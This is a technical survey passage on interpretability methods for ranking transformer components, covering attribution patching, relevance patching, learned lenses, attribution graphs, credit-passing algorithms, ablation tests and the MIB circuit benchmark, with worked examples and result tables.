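Results on small models also support taking gradients at points other than the end point. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), which covers models from a two-layer transformer to Pythia-70M, found that attribution scores correlated negatively with measured patching effects once training had converged, and used integrated gradients instead. *Whose Effect Is It?* found that an estimate from midpoint gradients was close to the exact effect at the point where the paper read the model's answer. On mirrored sets of prompts, the error with gradients from the starting point was about twice as large and had the opposite sign.

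### Relevance patching

Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the cost of attribution patching but change the backward pass. They replace the gradient with a coefficient $\rho_k$ from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for dividing a network's output among its parts:

$$\text{score} = (c_k-\tilde c_k)\cdot\rho_k .$$

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes this as an ordinary gradient through a replacement model that computes the same outputs but has different derivatives. The replacement follows three main rules:

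- It holds the scale of each normalisation fixed.
- It writes an activation function such as GELU as $x\,\Phi(x)$ and holds $\Phi(x)$ fixed. This replaces the slope at $x$ with the average slope between 0 and $x$.
- Where a gated neuron multiplies two readings of the stream, it halves the gradient, because ordinary differentiation credits the whole product to each of the two factors.

A fourth rule holds attention weights fixed, which removes all routes through queries and keys. Jafari and colleagues did not use it in their experiments.

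They compared the scores with exact patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts in which the two names swap roles. For five of the eight models, the table lists the correlation with exact patching, first for attribution patching and then for RelP.

| Model | MLP outputs | Residual stream | Attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.20 → 0.99 | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.01 → 0.96 | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 |
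| Pythia-410M | 0.50 → 0.95 | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.91 → 0.95 | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.47 → 0.62 | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 |

The improvement is largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream, where Nanda also found attribution patching weakest. For attention outputs in GPT-2 small, RelP is slightly worse. The last row is the most worrying, because Qwen2-7B is the largest model tested and even RelP agrees only moderately with exact patching there. One model isn't enough to tell whether size or architecture is the cause.

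Swapping two names is also a fairly easy test, since even noising and denoising largely agree on such pairs in GPT-2 small. The correlations depend heavily on the few largest effects, so we can learn little from them about the order of the rest. It also remains unclear whether RelP or AtP\* is better, because Jafari and colleagues compared RelP only with plain attribution patching.

RelP will still miss a neuron that is off on the original prompt but would switch on with the other prompt, because the neuron's average slope and local slope there are both near zero. RelP also holds the normalisation fixed, which removes the route through which entropy neurons have most of their effect, so it should underrate these neurons even though it estimates most MLP outputs better.

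### Learned readouts

Learned readouts are closer to DLA. They score a component from a single forward pass, but use a direction that allows for what later layers usually do. *U-Space* (2026) points out that the logit lens in effect treats all the layers after the one it reads as if they changed nothing, and DLA does the same for a single component. The tuned lens instead trains a matrix $A_\ell$ and a bias for each layer, so that the transformed residual stream predicts the model's final output as well as possible. Applied to one component, the matrix gives the score

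$$v\cdot(A_\ell\,c_k) = (A_\ell^\top v)\cdot c_k .$$

This can correct DLA for erasure that happens on every prompt. E's response to P is linear, so a linear map can represent it and reduce P's score from 2.0 to 0.6. A linear map should also be able to correct for much of the erasure of L0H2 in GELU-4L. However, the map is trained only to make accurate predictions, so it can give credit to a vector that tends to accompany the right answer even if later layers don't use that vector.

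The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, replaces the trained map with an average of the model's own derivatives. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), this average is

$$J_\ell = \text{mean of } \frac{\partial z_{t'}}{\partial x_t^{(\ell)}} \text{ over prompts and positions } t \le t' ,$$

where $x_t^{(\ell)}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $z_{t'}$ is the final stream at position $t'$. The readout direction for a token is its unembedding column, multiplied by the final gain and passed back through $J_\ell$. One only has to estimate the matrix once per model.

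This puts the Jacobian lens between DLA and attribution patching. DLA leaves out the response of later layers, attribution patching uses their response on the prompt in question, and $J_\ell$ uses their average response over many prompts and later positions. The lens was not designed to rank components. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) explains that the lens's top tokens describe what an activation disposes the model to say across contexts, not what the activation leads to in one context. The paper also relates the average Jacobian to the best linear readout. The two coincide when activations are normally distributed, and the paper analyses how they differ when activations are not normally distributed or the layers are nonlinear.

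A fixed linear map fails whenever the same vector should have opposite effects on different prompts. In GPT-2 small, for example, the position signal from the S-inhibition heads reduces the name movers' attention to one of two places, so the same vector favours "Mary" when "John" is in that place and "John" when "Mary" is. A linear map must assign the vector one effect on the logit difference between the two names. Over a balanced set of prompts, the best value is about zero, even though the signal has a large effect on each prompt. The gradient on a single prompt avoids this problem because it passes through that prompt's attention weights and values.

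Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, ranked heads by how much they write directly towards the answer from the part of a long text that contains the relevant fact, compared with the rest of the text. In several models, most of the top heads were in late layers, which could be just because early heads rarely write directly towards the answer. To check the ranking, they corrected the scores with a tuned lens, which is a learned readout. The corrected scores still favoured late layers in Gemma-3-27B.

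The top ten heads under exact patching in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B were also in the upper layers, but only two of the ten in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B were in the direct ranking's top ten. Finding the right layers is thus much easier than finding the right heads. Removing the direct ranking's top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B still destroyed the model's ability to answer the questions, so Gema and colleagues interpret these heads as mattering collectively. Because they ran the tuned-lens check and exact patching on different models, their results do not show whether the correction would have brought the two rankings closer.

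### Recent comparisons

No study yet seems to test AtP\*, EAP-IG, RelP and learned readouts against exact patching on the same models. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) comes closest for gradient methods. It studies mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks called experts. It compares first-order attribution patching, corrections with second derivatives at one and at five points, and integrated gradients with five points, but its attribution patching includes neither of the AtP\* corrections. Routing is hard for all of these methods because a small change can send a token to different experts, and a gradient cannot predict that jump.

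*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) shows that the accuracy of attribution patching can depend on the model. Vision-language-action models control robots based on images and written instructions. In one of them, GR00T N1.7, attribution patching estimates had a correlation of 0.946 with the effects measured by exact patching, and a rank correlation of 0.972. In another, π0.5, the largest positive estimate was for a type of change that had a negative effect under exact patching. For the other types, the estimates tracked the exact effects reasonably well in early layers but increasingly underestimated them in later ones. Even if the two methods agree on one model, the top components of another still need to be checked with exact patching.

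## Can indirect influence be summed over a whole graph of components?

Attribution patching doesn't show which of a component's paths to the output matter, and there are too many paths to patch each one. If every connection between components were linear, the strength of a path would be the product of the connection strengths along it, and matrix algebra could add up all the paths at once. Transformers aren't linear, so researchers have to hold parts of the computation fixed to get a linear graph, and the sum leaves out any influence that passes through those parts.

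### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built such graphs for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by Anthropic, where they work. They first replaced the MLP layers, whose neurons respond nonlinearly and often to several unrelated things. For this they trained a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that imitates the MLP outputs with learned features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

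$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'\le\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'} .$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ holds the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat y^\ell$ approximates the MLP output. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active on an average token.

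With these features in place of its MLP layers, the research model predicted the same next token as the original model in only 50% of test cases. (The test left out prompts that the original got wrong or answered with over 80% confidence.) The researchers therefore build a separate version of the model for each prompt. They add the difference between the true and imitated MLP outputs back in as constants, called error nodes, and freeze the attention weights and normalisation scales at their values from the original model's run on that prompt. This version exactly reproduces all of the original's activations and logits on the prompt.

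The only nonlinear parts left are the features' thresholds. An edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

$$E_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $w_{s\to t}$ measures how strongly what $s$ writes matches what $t$ reads, summed over all routes that don't pass through another feature. The incoming edges of a feature add up to its input before the threshold. One can compute $w_{s\to t}$ as a gradient, provided one blocks the gradient at every MLP output in between. Otherwise the edge would already contain indirect effects, and a sum over paths would count them twice.

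Because attention heads are not nodes in these graphs, a "direct" edge can run through several of them. A feature at an earlier token position can therefore have a direct edge to the logit, even though its direct effect as defined here is zero.

### The influence sum

To rank the nodes, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide the edges into each node by their total. The result is a matrix $M$, in which $M_{ts}$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes from node $s$. The entries of $M^2$ give the strength of all paths with two edges, those of $M^3$ all paths with three, and so on. The total influence is

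$$M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = (I-M)^{-1} - I .$$

The sum ends after finitely many terms because edges only run forward. Numbering the nodes in the order of computation gives $M$ zeros on and above its diagonal, so some power of $M$ is zero. The transcoder for the 18-layer model has 17 layers of features, so its longest path goes from a token's embedding through one feature per layer to the logit. This path has 18 edges, and all powers of $M$ from the 19th on are zero.

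Suppose a logit gets 80% of its input from feature G and 20% from feature F, and G gets half its input from F and half from feature H.

| Feature | Direct ($M$) | Through G ($M^2$) | Summed influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| F | 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.6 |
| H | 0 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.4 |

A ranking by direct edges would leave out H and put F far below G. The summed scores add up to 1.8 because, like total effects, they count the input that arrives through G more than once. Only the scores of F and H, the nodes where paths begin, add up to 1.

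Ameisen and colleagues use the influence sum to prune their graphs, which can have millions of edges even for short prompts. They keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the logits, and then the most important edges between them. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.

### Losing the signs

Taking absolute values counts erasure as support. To apply the influence sum to the four-component model, we assume A supplies what N copies, so that freezing attention doesn't block this route. A then provides 2.5 of N's 3.0, something else provides the remaining 0.5, and all of E's input comes from P. The absolute values of the four direct contributions add up to 6.5.

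| Component | Direct effect | Total effect | Summed influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 / 6.5 = 0.46 |
| A | 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.6 / 6.5 = 0.40 |
| P | 2.0 | 0.6 | 3.4 / 6.5 = 0.52 |
| E | −1.4 | −1.4 | 1.4 / 6.5 = 0.22 |

The sum picks up A, which DLA misses, but it also ranks P first. E removes most of what P writes, and the sum adds this removal to P's score as if it were further help. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative. This gives the right order, with N at 0.59, A at 0.51 and P at 0.39, but P's score is still two-thirds of N's, while its total effect is only a fifth of N's.

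Keeping the signs and skipping the division would give P its total effect of 0.6, as ordinary gradient attribution does. But pruning by that score might remove P and leave E in the graph with nothing to explain it. Unsigned influence is therefore better for deciding which nodes to show than for ranking them by importance.

### Errors and inactive features

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so any path traced back to one stops there. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the research model completes with "telephone", 61% of the influence began at the prompt's tokens and the rest came from errors. With a separate transcoder for each layer, only 37% began at the tokens. Errors can also dominate a graph. In a Haiku graph for a malware request written in scrambled capitals, almost all nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

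Inactive features have no nodes, so the graph can't show a backup that would switch on after an ablation. It also leaves out features that matter because something keeps them off. In Haiku, for example, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model invents facts about someone, we need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive.

The graph can also be simpler than the model. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a path through seven "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into features in layer 1. Merging them makes the graph easier to read but hides any exchange between "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features in the intermediate layers.

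### Explaining frozen attention

Freezing attention is the most serious limitation for finding indirect effects, because it removes every path through queries and keys. For example, the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small work mainly by changing where the name mover heads attend, and the graph would omit this effect.

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the problem with Haiku's completion of "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph connects the first "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" back to option B, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. They call the graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

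Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of what was missing. An attention score is a product of a query and a key, so if both residual streams are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features. Let $f_m$ be the vectors that the features contribute at the query position $i$, and $g_n$ those at the key position $j$. Then

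$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\sum_{m,n}(f_m W_Q)\cdot(g_n W_K) + \text{terms with biases and errors}.$$

They also calculate how much of each edge passes through each head. The number of possible sequences of heads between two layers grows exponentially with the distance between them, so they use features of the residual stream at every layer and draw edges only between neighbouring layers. Each edge then passes through at most one head. The drawback is that the steps through MLP layers are no longer linear.

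In the Aunt Sally example, two kinds of feature pairs explained the attention of the heads that carried "Sally". One raised attention to names in general, and the other to names of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues turned down the features for names of aunts and uncles on the "Sally" token, but only in what the chosen heads used to compute attention. Haiku then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted other typical names for an aunt. This required changing 3% to 10% of all heads, or fewer than half as many when the researchers froze the attention of the remaining heads. They suspect that later heads otherwise compensate, as in the Hydra effect.

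Another example shows that the heads on an edge can matter more than the features it connects. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Both answers traced back to fairly similar features on the word "banana", but through different heads. One group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and the other when they don't. Reducing a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed "Yes" to "No".

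The method explains attention scores, but the attention weight on one position also depends on the scores of all the others. Kamath and colleagues can see which feature pairs lower attention elsewhere, but they still have to look for the important ones by hand. Each term in a score belongs to a pair of features, whereas the influence sum is computed over edges between single features. The pairs explain why an edge exists but aren't included in the sum, so a feature that works only by redirecting attention still gets no influence score for it.

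### Checking the graphs by intervention

To test whether influence predicts the effect of removing a feature, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts. They measured how far the output distribution moved and correlated this with three scores. Summed influence predicted the change best, followed by the direct edge to the logit and then the feature's activation. In a similar test of one feature's effect on another, the rank correlation with influence was 0.72.

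This supports counting indirect paths, but the perturbation experiments kept attention at its original values, so they cannot reveal the routes that the graphs leave out. Freezing attention also makes direct edges between features almost certain to pass the test, so the experiments are a real test only of effects further along a path.

Those effects were less reliable. The researchers made the same changes in the original model and in the version that the graph describes, again with attention frozen in both. One layer later, the resulting changes still pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Over further layers they diverged considerably, especially in size, so long paths are the least certain part of the influence sum.

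### Passing credit back without training

Transcoders also take a lot of computation to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 3,800 hours on an H100, a type of AI chip, for a model with 9 billion parameters. Two methods from 2026 instead build a graph from a model's own heads and MLP layers, without training anything.

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) presents UNPACK, an algorithm that starts from each component's DLA and passes this credit backwards until it reaches the prompt's tokens. UNPACK treats both heads and MLP layers as weights that select among stored values. It passes an MLP layer's credit to the layer's neurons and then to the components that activated them. It passes a head's credit to the positions the head attended to, in proportion to what each supplied, and then divides it equally among the components that wrote the query, the key and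 the value.

The algorithm gives a third of each head's credit to its queries, a third to its keys and a third to its values, so routes that control attention receive credit, unlike in an attribution graph. But the equal split is an assumption, and some heads depend mainly on their queries while others depend mainly on their values.

UNPACK also keeps the signs, which causes a problem when inputs nearly cancel. If a component receives +10 and −9, dividing by their sum of 1 turns one unit of credit into +10 and −9 units, and the values can grow very large after a few steps. The algorithm therefore never divides by less than 80% of the sum of the absolute values, which is 15.2 here. The shares become +0.66 and −0.59, which add up to only 0.07 of the original unit. Without a floor, the resulting ranking of tokens was no better than chance on 15 prompts, while every floor from 20% upwards worked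 about equally well.

On 100 indirect-object prompts, the algorithm recovered three known connections in GPT-2 small. In at least 95% of the traces it found the expected earlier group, whose best head had a median rank of 3 or better. It also correctly linked the S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries, ranking them first among the heads that feed the queries but only tenth among those that feed the keys. These ranks exclude layer 0 heads, which otherwise fill many of the top places.

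Chen and colleagues also report rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.96 within layers between their interaction scores and the effects of ablation, in five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. However, each score measures a single connection before any credit is passed back through the graph, so the correlations are evidence for the individual edges, not the sum over paths.

*Circuit Fingerprints* likewise adds indirect importance to direct importance, but compares two prompts. It runs the right and the wrong answer token through the model on their own and takes the difference between their final states as the answer direction. A component's direct importance $S_i$ is how far its output moves along this direction when the prompt changes. Working back from the last layer, the method then computes

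$$T_i = S_i + \sum_{j>i} T_j\,r_{i\to j},$$

where $T_i$ is the total importance of component $i$ and $r_{i\to j}$ is its share in what a later component $j$ receives. For a head, this share combines queries, keys and values, weighted by the Shapley values described earlier. (The published pseudocode multiplies by $T_j$ twice, apparently by mistake.)

*Circuit Fingerprints* compared its circuits with those from the gradient methods EAP and EAP-IG on up to three tasks in four models. One measure was the gap between a circuit's performance and the full model's. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, this gap was 0.06 for the new method and 0.03 for both gradient methods. Across the 11 combinations of task and model, the new method was better than EAP once, equal three times and worse seven times, and it never matched EAP-IG. The new method ignores normalisation. It also considers only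 the last token position, so it can't measure what the induction and duplicate-token heads write at the second "John".

### Contribution and causal need

All these graphs measure contributions to an actual run, but whether a component was necessary depends on what would have happened without it. Removing a head that has backups may change little even if its measured contribution is large, while a head that only redirects attention can have a small measured contribution and still be necessary.

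Chen and colleagues found many false positives of another kind in layer 0. Its heads received a lot of credit on every prompt, whether or not the task was present. To detect this, they compared indirect-object prompts with matched prompts in which no name is repeated. The table shows what share of the credit passed back from the S-inhibition heads went to each of four earlier heads, on average.

| Head | Role in the known circuit | Repeated name | No repeated name |
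|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | duplicate-token | 4.39% | 0.21% |
| 5.5 | induction | 3.01% | 0.25% |
| 0.11 | none | 13.86% | 14.40% |
| 0.1 | duplicate-token | 10.82% | 14.65% |

Heads 3.0 and 5.5 lose almost all their credit when there is no repetition to detect, while head 0.11 keeps its share. Chen and colleagues compare layer-0 heads to a bias term, a constant that the model adds whatever the input. But head 0.1 also keeps its credit, although Wang and colleagues had found by intervention that it belongs to the circuit. Discarding every head whose credit stays the same would remove many false positives, but also head 0.1. The comparison also requires a matched prompt without the task, which Chen and colleagues did not have for "greater-than".

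### How many components does a prediction need?

In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) compared contribution and need in a model he trained himself, using the architecture of GPT-2 small. He counted each neuron and each single channel of an attention head as a component, for a total of 46,080. He then ranked the components by direct contribution to the logit of the predicted token and counted how many were needed to reach 90%. The count depended almost entirely on which total the 90% was measured against.

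| Total | Typical size, if the net is 1 | Components needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Net contribution | 1 | 53 |
| All positive contributions | 21 | 11,974 |
| All contributions without their signs | 41 | 23,971 |

The counts are medians over 115 predictions. They differ so much because contributions against the predicted token added up to about 20 times the net contribution. Cancellation was even stronger inside the model, where about a dozen earlier components were enough to reach 90% of a neuron's net input, but many thousands were needed to reach 90% of its absolute input. An influence matrix built from absolute values would spread a neuron's credit over all those thousands of components.

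Oskin considers the net count the right one, and it avoids treating opposing contributions as part of the answer. But 53 is only the smallest number of components whose contributions could add up to 90% of the net. Further down the ranking, the running total rises to about 21 times the net before the negative contributions bring it back down. The count alone therefore doesn't show that the first 53 components are responsible for the net.

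Oskin therefore removed the top-ranked components, and the prediction changed after a median of 13 removals. Removing the same number at random rarely changed it. The logit of the predicted token fell by only 42% to 50% of the sum of the removed contributions, a shortfall he attributes to self-repair.

He also looked for small sets of components that could produce the prediction alone, with every other component at that token position set to zero. His search starts from the components whose removal changed the answer. If one of them no longer receives the input it needs, the search adds the earlier components that supply it. At the end, it removes every component that the set doesn't need to produce the prediction. The median set had eight components. The eight components with the largest direct contributions reproduced the prediction in only 7% of cases, and eight random ones never did.

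The low figure for the top eight is strong evidence against selecting components by direct contribution. The components that write the answer need others to supply their input. However, the sets are not unique. When Oskin started the search from random components, a fifth of the resulting sets shared no member with the original ones. The sets also apply to only one token position, while the rest of the prompt runs normally.

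Counting all the components that feed into a prediction, directly or through other components, gives a much larger number. In 12 models by other developers, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, a prediction drew on 1% to 3% of all components. In a model the size of GPT-2 small, this would be roughly 500 to 1,400 components.

### Graphs of parameters

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, made causal need part of how they divide a model. They split its weight matrices instead of its activations. Each matrix $W$ becomes a sum of simple pieces,

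$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top},$$

where $V_c$ determines what a piece reads and $U_c$ what it writes. Training adjusts the pieces so that as few as possible are necessary on any one input. The unnecessary ones must also be removable in any combination, including combinations that an adversarial procedure selects to do the most damage.

This condition is stricter than requiring a large contribution. Suppose that a main component and its backup can each produce the answer. If the method marked only the main one as necessary, the condition would be met, because the model could still produce the answer without the backup. If it marked neither, the condition would fail, because the adversarial procedure could remove both and the model would lose the answer. The condition therefore prevents the method from mistaking redundant components for unimportant ones, although it allows more than one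 choice of which to keep.

Bushnaq and colleagues then connect the pieces in attribution graphs and use the graphs to study how the model chooses gendered pronouns and closes brackets. They split the query and key matrices the same way as the other matrices, so the pieces also describe how attention forms. Many of the pieces span several heads. So far the researchers have applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, about half the size of GPT-2 small.

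## How can a ranking of components be tested?

If a ranking is right, removing its top components should worsen the model's answer more than removing others, and a model that keeps only those components should still give the answer. Researchers test both predictions, and also compare rankings with the results of exact patching or with a circuit that someone has already worked out. A ranking can do well on one test and badly on another because the tests measure different kinds of importance.

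### Removing the top components or keeping only them

A 2020 definition, which Kadem and Zheng (2026) discuss in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, requires an explanation to pass two tests. Removing the components identified as important should do a lot of damage (comprehensiveness), and removing all the others should do little (sufficiency).

In the four-component model, the intact logit difference is 3.7. The table gives the results of both tests for the top two components by direct effect and the top two by total effect.

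| Ranking | Top two | Logit difference without them | Logit difference with only them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | N, P | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Total effect | N, A | 0.6 | 3.1 |

The ranking by direct effect does better when each ranking's top two components are removed, because N and P write almost everything that supports the answer. If only the top two are kept, the ranking by total effect does better, because N contributes just 0.5 without A.

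If the replacement values come from a contrasting prompt, removing a set is the same as noising it, and keeping only that set is the same as denoising it. The two tests therefore disagree for the same reasons that the two directions of patching do. For example, a set that includes N but not its backup B may pass when kept alone but fail when removed.

*S^3martCirc* (2026) tests a method for finding circuits by removing the nodes it selects. On the indirect-object task in a Llama model, removing the method's 35-node circuit reduced accuracy by 69%, while removing a competing method's circuits, which averaged about 48 nodes, reduced it by less than 6%. However, removing nodes that the model needs for any text would also cause a large drop in accuracy.

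### Which sets to compare with

Removing any five heads may do some damage, so a removal test needs other sets for comparison. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, gave GPT-2 small 200 sequences of four random words followed by the first three again, which the model had to complete with the fourth. Huang zeroed each head in turn and measured how much the log-probability of the fourth word fell. Huang used half of the sequences to select the five heads with the largest effects, and the other half to test them against random sets and sets matched by layer.

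On the second half, the five selected heads had an average effect of 0.412. The average was 0.029 for 1,000 random sets of five heads, and 0.051 for 1,000 sets with the same number of heads from each layer as the selected five. None of these sets had an effect as large as that of the selected five.

The comparison sets reuse the same 144 measured effects, and the order of the heads was almost identical in the two halves (a rank correlation of 0.974), so the top heads in one half were almost certain to outrank random heads in the other. The test therefore shows only that the ranking is stable, and a stable ranking can still favour heads that matter for every task. Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, and none is among the induction heads 5.1, 5.5 and 6.9, even though the task is a simple form of induction.

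To check whether the effects were specific to copying, Huang subtracted each head's effect on addition problems. The selected heads then had only a weak advantage over random ones (p = 0.078), and a weaker one in a larger run (p = 0.274). In the same check on DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, the selected heads had a clear advantage (p = 0.001).

Accuracy would have been a poor measure for these comparisons. GPT-2 small got every addition problem wrong, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. It got 99.5% of the copying sequences right, but an ablation can make it much less confident on them without changing its top prediction. The log-probability still varies in both cases.

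Huang also found a programming error in an existing implementation that makes its ranking meaningless. In GPT-2 small, each head supplies 64 of the 768 numbers that enter a layer's output matrix. The matrix mixes them, so each of the 768 output numbers can depend on every head. The faulty code zeroes 64 numbers after the matrix, which removes a slice of all the heads' combined output instead of one head's contribution. In GPT-2 small, the resulting effects had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two rankings had no heads in common in their top five. In DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001, and the top fives again had no overlap. The solution is to zero the head's 64 numbers before they enter the matrix. Random comparison sets might not reveal the error, because the wrong slices could also have stable effects.

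### Comparing with patching or a known circuit

A ranking agrees better with exact patching when it places components with a large individual total effect near the top. It scores worse if it ranks heads with good backups highly, even if removing those heads together would stop the model from producing the answer.

Testing a ranking against a known circuit favors components that the method used to find the circuit could detect. *IBCircuit* (2026) keeps between 10% and 100% of a model's nodes, in steps of 10%, and counts how many circuit nodes and how many other nodes each set includes. The paper's method beat its competitors on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small but did worse than ACDC on "greater-than". The smallest set has more than a dozen nodes in a model of this size, so the test gives little information about the order of the top few nodes.

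For reasons like these, *CircuitKIT* reports recovered behaviour, overlap with other circuits and the results of ablation as separate measurements.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

In 2025, Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which standardises the test of keeping only the top components. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark and reports on a competition that used it. The part of MIB that tests circuits covers four tasks: the indirect-object task, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions from the easy and challenge sets of the ARC dataset. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, each tested only on tasks where its accuracy is at least 75%.

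A method assigns a score to every edge or component, and MIB uses the scores to build nine circuits with between 0.1% and 50% of the model's edges. Everything outside a circuit takes its value from a contrasting prompt. The circuit's faithfulness is

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(\text{model}) - m(\emptyset)},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference and $\emptyset$ is the circuit with no edges. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer as strongly as the full model does. With $C_k$ for the circuit that contains a share $k$ of the edges, the benchmark's two scores are

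$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 F(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - F(C_k)|\,dk .$$

A higher circuit performance ratio (CPR) is better, as is a lower circuit-model distance (CMD). In the four-component model, a circuit of N, A and P has a logit difference of 5.1 because it leaves out E, so its faithfulness is 5.1/3.7 ≈ 1.38. The extra 0.38 improves the circuit's CPR but is treated as an error in its CMD. CPR is therefore suited to finding components that help the answer, and CMD to explaining everything the model does on the task, including what works against the answer.

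The table gives some of the scores on the benchmark's private test data. EAP and EAP-IG are the gradient methods for scoring edges, and the edge-selection entry is one of the competition's submissions.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small: CMD | CPR | IOI, Gemma 2: CMD | CPR | Multiple choice, Llama 3.1: CMD | CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | – | 0.69 | – | 0.74 | – |
| EAP, average values | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
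| EAP, contrasting prompt | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.06 | 1.29 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.04 | 3.20 | 0.14 | 1.05 |
| Edge selection | 0.02 | 1.89 | 0.04 | 3.01 | 0.45 | 1.22 |

(IOI is the indirect-object task. The second row takes the replacement values for EAP's scores from averages instead of a contrasting prompt.)

A method would get a CMD of 0.75 if its circuits recovered nothing until they included half of the edges, and faithfulness then rose in a straight line to 1. Random edges do about that badly, so the better gradient methods clearly do better than chance. But circuits with up to 10% of the edges make up only a tenth of the area under the curve, so two methods could disagree completely about the top 1% of edges and still get nearly the same score.

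EAP-IG's CPR of 3.20 in Gemma 2 means that the circuits' preference for the right answer was on average over three times as strong as the full model's. The same circuits could not also have a CMD of 0.04, because CMD is never smaller than the distance between CPR and 1. The benchmark must therefore build different circuits for the two measures. Most likely it ranks edges by signed attribution score for CPR and by absolute attribution score for CMD. If so, one set of attribution scores gives two rankings, and each does well on a different measure.

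Exact edge patching takes far more compute than EAP-IG but does not always score higher. On the indirect-object task, its CPR in GPT-2 small was 2.30, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG, but in Qwen2.5 it was 1.21, compared with 1.63 for EAP-IG. Exact patching measures each edge separately, while the benchmark tests the selected edges together.

Rankings of whole components are at a disadvantage because including a component in a circuit means counting all its outgoing edges. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, node attribution patching has a CPR of 0.28, hardly more than the 0.25 it would get if its circuits recovered nothing until they included half of the edges. But on the multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, its CPR is 1.69, well above EAP-IG's 1.05.

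The benchmark also includes InterpBench, a model built to contain a known circuit. EAP's results matched that circuit slightly better when it used average values (0.78) than when it used values from a contrasting prompt (0.73). But in GPT-2 small, the version with average values was less faithful, with a CMD about ten times that of the other version.

### Later results on the benchmark

Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit part of the 2025 competition. One team averaged the scores of three gradient methods and a pruning method, and achieved the highest CPR, 2.43, on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Another team (last row of the table) resampled the training data and discarded edges whose scores kept changing sign. This method had some of the best CMD scores but also the 0.45 in Llama 3.1, on a test set of only 50 questions. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method clearly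 wins and that the best one depends on the measure. They did not compare how much computation the methods need.

In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reported CMD scores for RelP, the relevance method, in Llama 3.1. RelP was the best method on three tasks and the second best on the other two, compared with the results in the original benchmark paper.

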